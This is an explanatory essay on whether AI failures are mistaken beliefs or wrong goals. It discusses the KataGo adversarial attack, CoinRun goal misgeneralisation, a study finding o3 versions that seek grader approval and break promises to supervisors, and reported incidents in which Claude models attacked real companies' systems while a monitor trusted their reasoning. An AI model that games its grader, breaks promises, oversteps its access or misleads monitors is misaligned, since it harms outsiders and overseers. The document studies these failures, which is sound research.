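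This doesn't prove that human and model errors have no common cause. Even among people, conjunction errors about strangers and about coloured chips seem to share only part of their cause. A common cause might also be quite general. Any reasoner that has learned from experience which conclusions are usually true will find it useful to consider plausibility, and may do so when it shouldn't. An interpreter can reasonably use human biases to guess where a model will go wrong, as long as they test each guess separately.

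### Where the hard and soft lines disagree

The hard line and the soft line can both easily explain why GPT-5-mini guesses when the rules reward guessing, since guessing is then reasonable. They disagree about DeepSeek-V3, which named birthdays when told to answer only if it knew them. On the soft line, the model doesn't know the date and has the specific defect of answering even when it has almost no chance of being right. A defender of the hard line would say that nobody can coherently understand "only if you know", have no idea of the date and name one anyway, so the interpreter should stop talking about beliefs and talk about training. Both descriptions predict that the model will invent a date for the next obscure person. The soft line has the advantage with newer models because it also suggests that telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer might reduce the error.

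The hard line is the better guide for the ciphers. A soft-line interpreter could list the shifts that GPT-4 could decode, then add entries for acronyms, sorting and so on. The entries are connected by how often people have written such things on the internet, which GPT-4 didn't believe, want or reason from. The interpreter has to take the design stance to predict the next entry because a description of the model's beliefs and goals leaves out this frequency, not because the errors were irrational, as the hard line holds. The interpreter can still say that GPT-4 was trying to decode the message, which is why it produced an English sentence and not a recipe.

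Content effects strongly favour the soft line. To predict that a model will accept the argument about cats, an interpreter has to know that the model believes some cats purr. The hard line requires the interpreter to stop attributing beliefs as soon as the model reasons badly, which would discard the information needed to predict the error.

Framing effects are difficult for the soft line, which would say that the model prefers one of the two plans but that wording sometimes overrides this preference. When a change of wording raises the rate at which the model chooses an option from 4.3 to 68.8 per cent, there is no more reason to think that one wording reveals what the model really prefers than that the other does. The hard line, which attributes no preference here, seems closer to the truth. Dennett's mild realism leads to the same conclusion. An interpreter who knows the wording can predict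 the choice fairly well, and there may be no further fact about which option the model prefers.

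## Game programs and AI agents: mistake or different goal

A program that plays a board game is easier to interpret than a model whose preferences change with the wording of a question, because nearly everything the program does makes sense as an attempt to win. If it keeps losing in the same way, the interpreter can still assume that it is trying to win and look for a false belief or a missing skill. An agent that learned its behaviour from rewards is harder to interpret because it may have learned to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. It can then fail at the task they set while achieving that goal.

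### A champion with a blind spot

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The program KataGo plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring, which KataGo fails to defend in time.

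KataGo combines a neural network's judgement of a position with a search through possible continuations. Searching more makes it stronger, but did not protect it from this attack:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo had an extra safeguard in the first two rows, so the last row isn't strictly comparable. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 positions KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, because it has learned little more than how to exploit this weakness. Human experts have beaten several superhuman programs by copying the trick.

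KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by training the program on games against such attackers. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new attacker still won 65 per cent of games against a network from December 2023. The developers then added positions from that attacker's games to the training. Another attacker won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network, the latest in the study, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The retraining seems to have made the attack harder without removing the weakness.

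An opponent might say that KataGo "thinks the ring is safe", much as the program designer said that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark helps predict that KataGo will play elsewhere while the ring is in danger. It may also be more than a figure of speech, because KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning from each position, and this estimate guides its choice of moves. If the estimate stays high when the ring is doomed, KataGo has an internal state that functions much like a false belief.

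But evidence ought to correct a false belief, and KataGo can see the whole board. It can examine 10 million positions and still lose most of the time. A general belief that rings are safe should also affect how it attacks, because it wouldn't bother to surround an opponent's ring. Unless someone finds such effects, it is safer to say that KataGo lacks the skill of judging rings. It is more like the pupil who never borrows when subtracting than like the commuter with a misprinted timetable. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and an opponent with the same blind spot would rarely have exploited the error, just as the pupil's faulty rule went unnoticed in problems that needed no borrowing.

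Wang and colleagues' earlier attack shows that whether a move is an error can depend on the rules used to judge it. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed as though the area were safely its own. Human players would normally agree to remove such hopeless stones before counting. But under the computer rules KataGo was supposed to follow, the stones cancelled the territory and KataGo lost. Wang and colleagues stopped this attack with the safeguard, a fixed rule against passing while a pass could still affect the result, but nobody has found such a simple rule for the rings.

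### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. They used *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. The agent became good at the game. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies.

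During training, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" predicted the same moves in every level, so an interpreter could not choose between them by watching. Moving the coin makes their predictions differ. Langosco and colleagues call the result *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but it pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. An agent that dies or gets stuck shows a failure of capability instead.

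Dennett's first revision would be that the agent wants the coin but falsely believes it is at the end, where it has always been. If so, the agent should look elsewhere when it reaches the end and finds no coin. In one case described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained differently went back for the coin, while the standard agent stayed stuck. One example can't settle the matter, but the standard agent's behaviour is consistent with the coin never having mattered to it. Langosco and colleagues also mention that an agent might fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. For an agent this simple, there may be little difference between failing to recognise the coin and not wanting it.

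In the 2023 study, the standard agent got the coin in 59 per cent of the altered levels, but this score alone doesn't show that getting the coin was part of its goal. An agent running right will often hit a coin that happens to be in its way. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.5 per cent of the levels, and the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

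Langosco and colleagues also propose a way of deciding whether an agent has a goal at all. They compare two explanations of its path τ through a level. The first averages over possible goals *R*, and the second over fixed routines *d* that follow no goal:

*P*<sub>agent</sub>(τ) = Σ *P*(τ given *R*) × *P*(*R*)

*P*<sub>device</sub>(τ) = Σ *P*(τ given *d*) × *P*(*d*)

If the agent earns little reward but *P*<sub>agent</sub> is usually larger than the average probability under the routines, they count the failure as goal misgeneralisation. Suppose an agent takes a path with a probability of 0.2 if it wants to go right and 0.01 if it wants the coin. If the two goals are equally likely beforehand, *P*<sub>agent</sub> is the average of these, 0.105. If the routines give the path an average probability of 0.001, the interpreter should attribute a goal, and the chance that the goal is to go right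 is 0.1/0.105, or about 95 per cent. This is close to a numerical version of choosing between the intentional stance and the design stance. The answer depends on which goals and routines the interpreter considers, and on how likely each one seemed at the start.

The goal of going right is well supported, but it doesn't describe the whole agent. One part of the agent's network chose the moves and another estimated how much reward was coming, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. An interpreter can still predict the agent's path from the part that chose the moves.

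Another of their agents had to collect keys to open chests, and earned a reward only for opening them. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to pick up every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. This resembles a miser's hoarding of money, which may or may not be a mistake. By the designers' standard the agent wasted its time, but if an interpreter says that it wants keys, collecting them all was not an error.

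In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere in the level after training with coins scattered over only the last fifth of it.

### Changing a belief to find a goal

These experiments used small networks in simple games, and the same question is harder to test in language models. During reinforcement learning, an automatic *grader* scores a model's work, for example by checking whether its code passes some tests. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model whose goal is to do what they intend will behave the same as one whose goal is the grader's approval. An experimenter could tell the model that the grader and the developers disagree, but a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In some trials, a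 model chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, change the model's beliefs before the test. They write thousands of fictional articles, memos and manuals in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then do ordinary programming tasks that don't mention the preferences.

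Suppose the grader likes double quotation marks in the first set of documents and single ones in the second. If the first copy uses double marks 70 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the difference of 50 points shows how far the model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues usually convert the percentages to log-odds, so that habits that are already very common or very rare can still register a change:

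ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 2.2

The documents have to describe two parties who disagree. In early trials, they mentioned only one. Højmark and colleagues had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it read that European law required a certain style, it concluded that the leadership must want that style too and adopted it. A model that learns only what the grader likes might similarly infer that users like the same things and be trying to please the users.

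To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it failed to show that the user-pleasing model put users above the grader. They think their training was too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader. This is plausible, but the evidence for the method would be stronger if it had also worked on a better-trained model.

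They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions on average followed the grader more, while conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. A test of honesty on an early and a late version gave the most striking result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

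| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promises mainly when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, though in that case the leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. Someone who saw only the 9 per cent would miss this and call it honest. Its behaviour in both columns is fairly rational if we attribute to it a strong desire for the grader's approval. The 87 per cent is close to the rate before it had read any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

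Other models gave similar results. A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests followed the grader more than the original did. The average difference rose from 33 to 86 points. For a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The method works only if the documents change what the model believes, but the models sometimes recalled a preference when asked and not while coding. If a model's behaviour doesn't change, it may not care about the grader, or it may not have thought of the documents. Training on the documents may also have had effects that Højmark and colleagues didn't look for. They studied mostly short tasks and only one run of o3. They also don't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

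Even so, this method is considerably better than watching a model and guessing. The experimenter supplies the belief and observes which desire the model acts on, so the interpreter no longer has to infer beliefs and desires together. The interpreter must still assume that the model acts sensibly on its beliefs, since behaviour alone can't rule out an agent that works against its own wishes, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

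### Did the models think it was a simulation?

In 2026 several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a piece of hidden information in a fictional company's system. It was told that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. When Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, in July 2026, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation, which would make the incidents mistakes of fact.

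In September, Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. A model might have sincerely believed that everything was simulated, discounted evidence that it wasn't, or not cared. Anthropic's researchers used four kinds of evidence to decide:

- They read the reasoning that the models had written before each action, although models don't write down everything that influences them.
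- They interrupted copies of the record with questions, such as whether anything real was at risk. The wording of a question affected the answers.
- They examined the models' internal activity with tools that translate it into words. These tools can invent things.
- They edited the record and let the model continue from that point, to find out which changes would stop it. The edited scenes may not have been fully realistic.

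The last of these is the most useful for an interpreter, because the three diagnoses predict different responses to an edit. The three models that Anthropic studied in depth responded as follows:

| Model | What it said about the systems | What made little difference | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Records of a long-established business | A note forbidding access |
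| Internal research model | Simulated, until near the end | In most reruns, a real company's name | A line in its own reasoning saying the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Signs that they were real | A plain statement that they were real |

Opus 4.7 didn't think it was in a simulation, but it took a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target to be part of the exercise. When asked, it usually said it had permission. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. The model could have corrected this false belief by asking itself a single question about permission, but in reruns it raised that question only 1.5 per cent of the time.

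The internal research model took more care. It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and eventually stopped when it recognised a real company. This was partly luck, because it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of reruns from that point. When the researchers let it abandon the exercise without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target. An agent indifferent to real harm would have had less reason to leave.

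Mythos 5 is the hardest to interpret. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its steps. Its claim that it didn't know the systems were real is open to the same doubt as the claim of Dennett's man, who watched someone load a gun and then said he didn't know it was loaded.

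However, the contrast between 79 and 1 per cent somewhat exaggerates the fault. The fresh copies didn't know that the instructions had ruled out internet access, and a sensible agent would give that some weight. If the model starts with a 1 per cent probability that the systems are real, and then sees something ten times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one, Bayes' rule raises the probability to only 9 per cent. The model can still reasonably think the systems are simulated. But a second, independent sign of the same strength raises the probability to 50 per cent, and a third to 91 per cent. A model that explains away each sign separately and returns to 1 per cent each time is reasoning badly, even if no single step looks foolish.

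Other results suggest that Mythos 5 also cared too little about being wrong. At one point in the record, signs that the systems were real led it to say they might be real about 88 per cent of the time, up from about 11 per cent, but it acted outside the exercise about as often as before. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. Asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent and carried on. Just as a 10 per cent chance of a predator is a good reason to run, a 5 per cent chance of harming strangers is a good reason to stop and check.

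The agent mostly stood down when a message stated plainly that the systems were real, although in 22 per cent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan. So "it didn't care" is also too simple. The best description combines a biased reading of the evidence with too much willingness to take risks, which matches Anthropic's two main findings, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". The soft line allows this description, which predicts the pattern better than either a sincere mistake or complete indifference.

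It may be impossible to say exactly what Mythos 5 believed. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when the question came as a private note, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Readings of its internal activity showed signs of "this is real" in 19 per cent of the steps where it wrote that things were simulated, but Anthropic considers this weak evidence. On Dennett's mild realism, there may be no further fact about what it believed. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

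An interpreter who trusts a model's own account can be badly misled. When Anthropic tested an automatic monitor on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

### Consistent failure or a hot mess

Four separate runs of Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for their target. A failure that recurs like this is easier to predict than one that happens once in twenty attempts. Hägele and colleagues divided models' errors into bias and scatter to learn which kind of failure to expect as AI systems become more capable. A system might consistently pursue the wrong goal, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no stable goal.

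Agents that fix software bugs showed the same link between length and scatter as models that answer questions. When an agent took more actions than usual on a given task, its repairs varied more in which of the software's tests they passed.

Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. In the larger networks, bias shrank faster than scatter. These networks seem to have learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the failures of advanced AI may therefore look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

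Consistency is a poor guide to whether an agent has the wrong goal. The Go program KataGo consistently loses ring-shaped groups of stones while trying to win, and the CoinRun agent consistently misses coins while trying to go right. Both failures count as bias, but only the CoinRun agent has the wrong goal. Inconsistent behavior can also hide a goal. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably because opponents could exploit a pattern, but she is trying to win their money whether or not she bluffs.

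The experiments also have limitations. Some questions may have only one answer that a short argument could support but several that a long argument could. Longer reasoning would then produce more scatter because of the question, not a weakness in the model. The imitation experiment gave every network the correct target to learn from, so the small networks' bias reflected a lack of ability, and the experiment couldn't show how often a capable network would learn the wrong goal.

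Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks rewarded roughly the right things, and they accept that this is an important limitation. They expect that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as other errors shrink. Højmark and colleagues' results for o3 make this a serious possibility. The two studies are compatible, since an agent may come to seek its grader's approval more reliably and still fail erratically on long tasks.

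### Choosing a remedy

The diagnosis matters because a remedy for one kind of failure may do nothing for another. The remedy for a false belief is information. Opus 4.7 needed to know that it had no permission, and in every rerun a clear note from the operator ended its attacks on the real company.

Giving the model more information helps less when it reasons badly about what it already has. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped immediately 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if three of its own turns had followed. A fresh copy of the model might judge the evidence better, as the experiment with isolated pieces of evidence suggests. Training can also help. Anthropic gave one version of Mythos 5 more practice at tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including some where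 the right response was to accept failure. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, that version averaged 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released version.

Combining several attempts is the simplest remedy for scattered errors. If a model's squared bias is 64 and its variance is 36, averaging nine independent answers reduces the variance to 4 but leaves the squared bias at 64. Averaging therefore wouldn't fix KataGo's blind spot. It also helps little when an agent's first attempt has already deleted a file.

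If an agent has the wrong goal, better information may only help it pursue that goal. For example, if a model wants its grader's approval, explaining exactly what the grader checks will help the model please it. The developers of a CoinRun agent can move the coin so that going right no longer earns the reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that changing the tasks in this way may not work for a model that seeks its grader's approval, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will score well on every training task, however varied.
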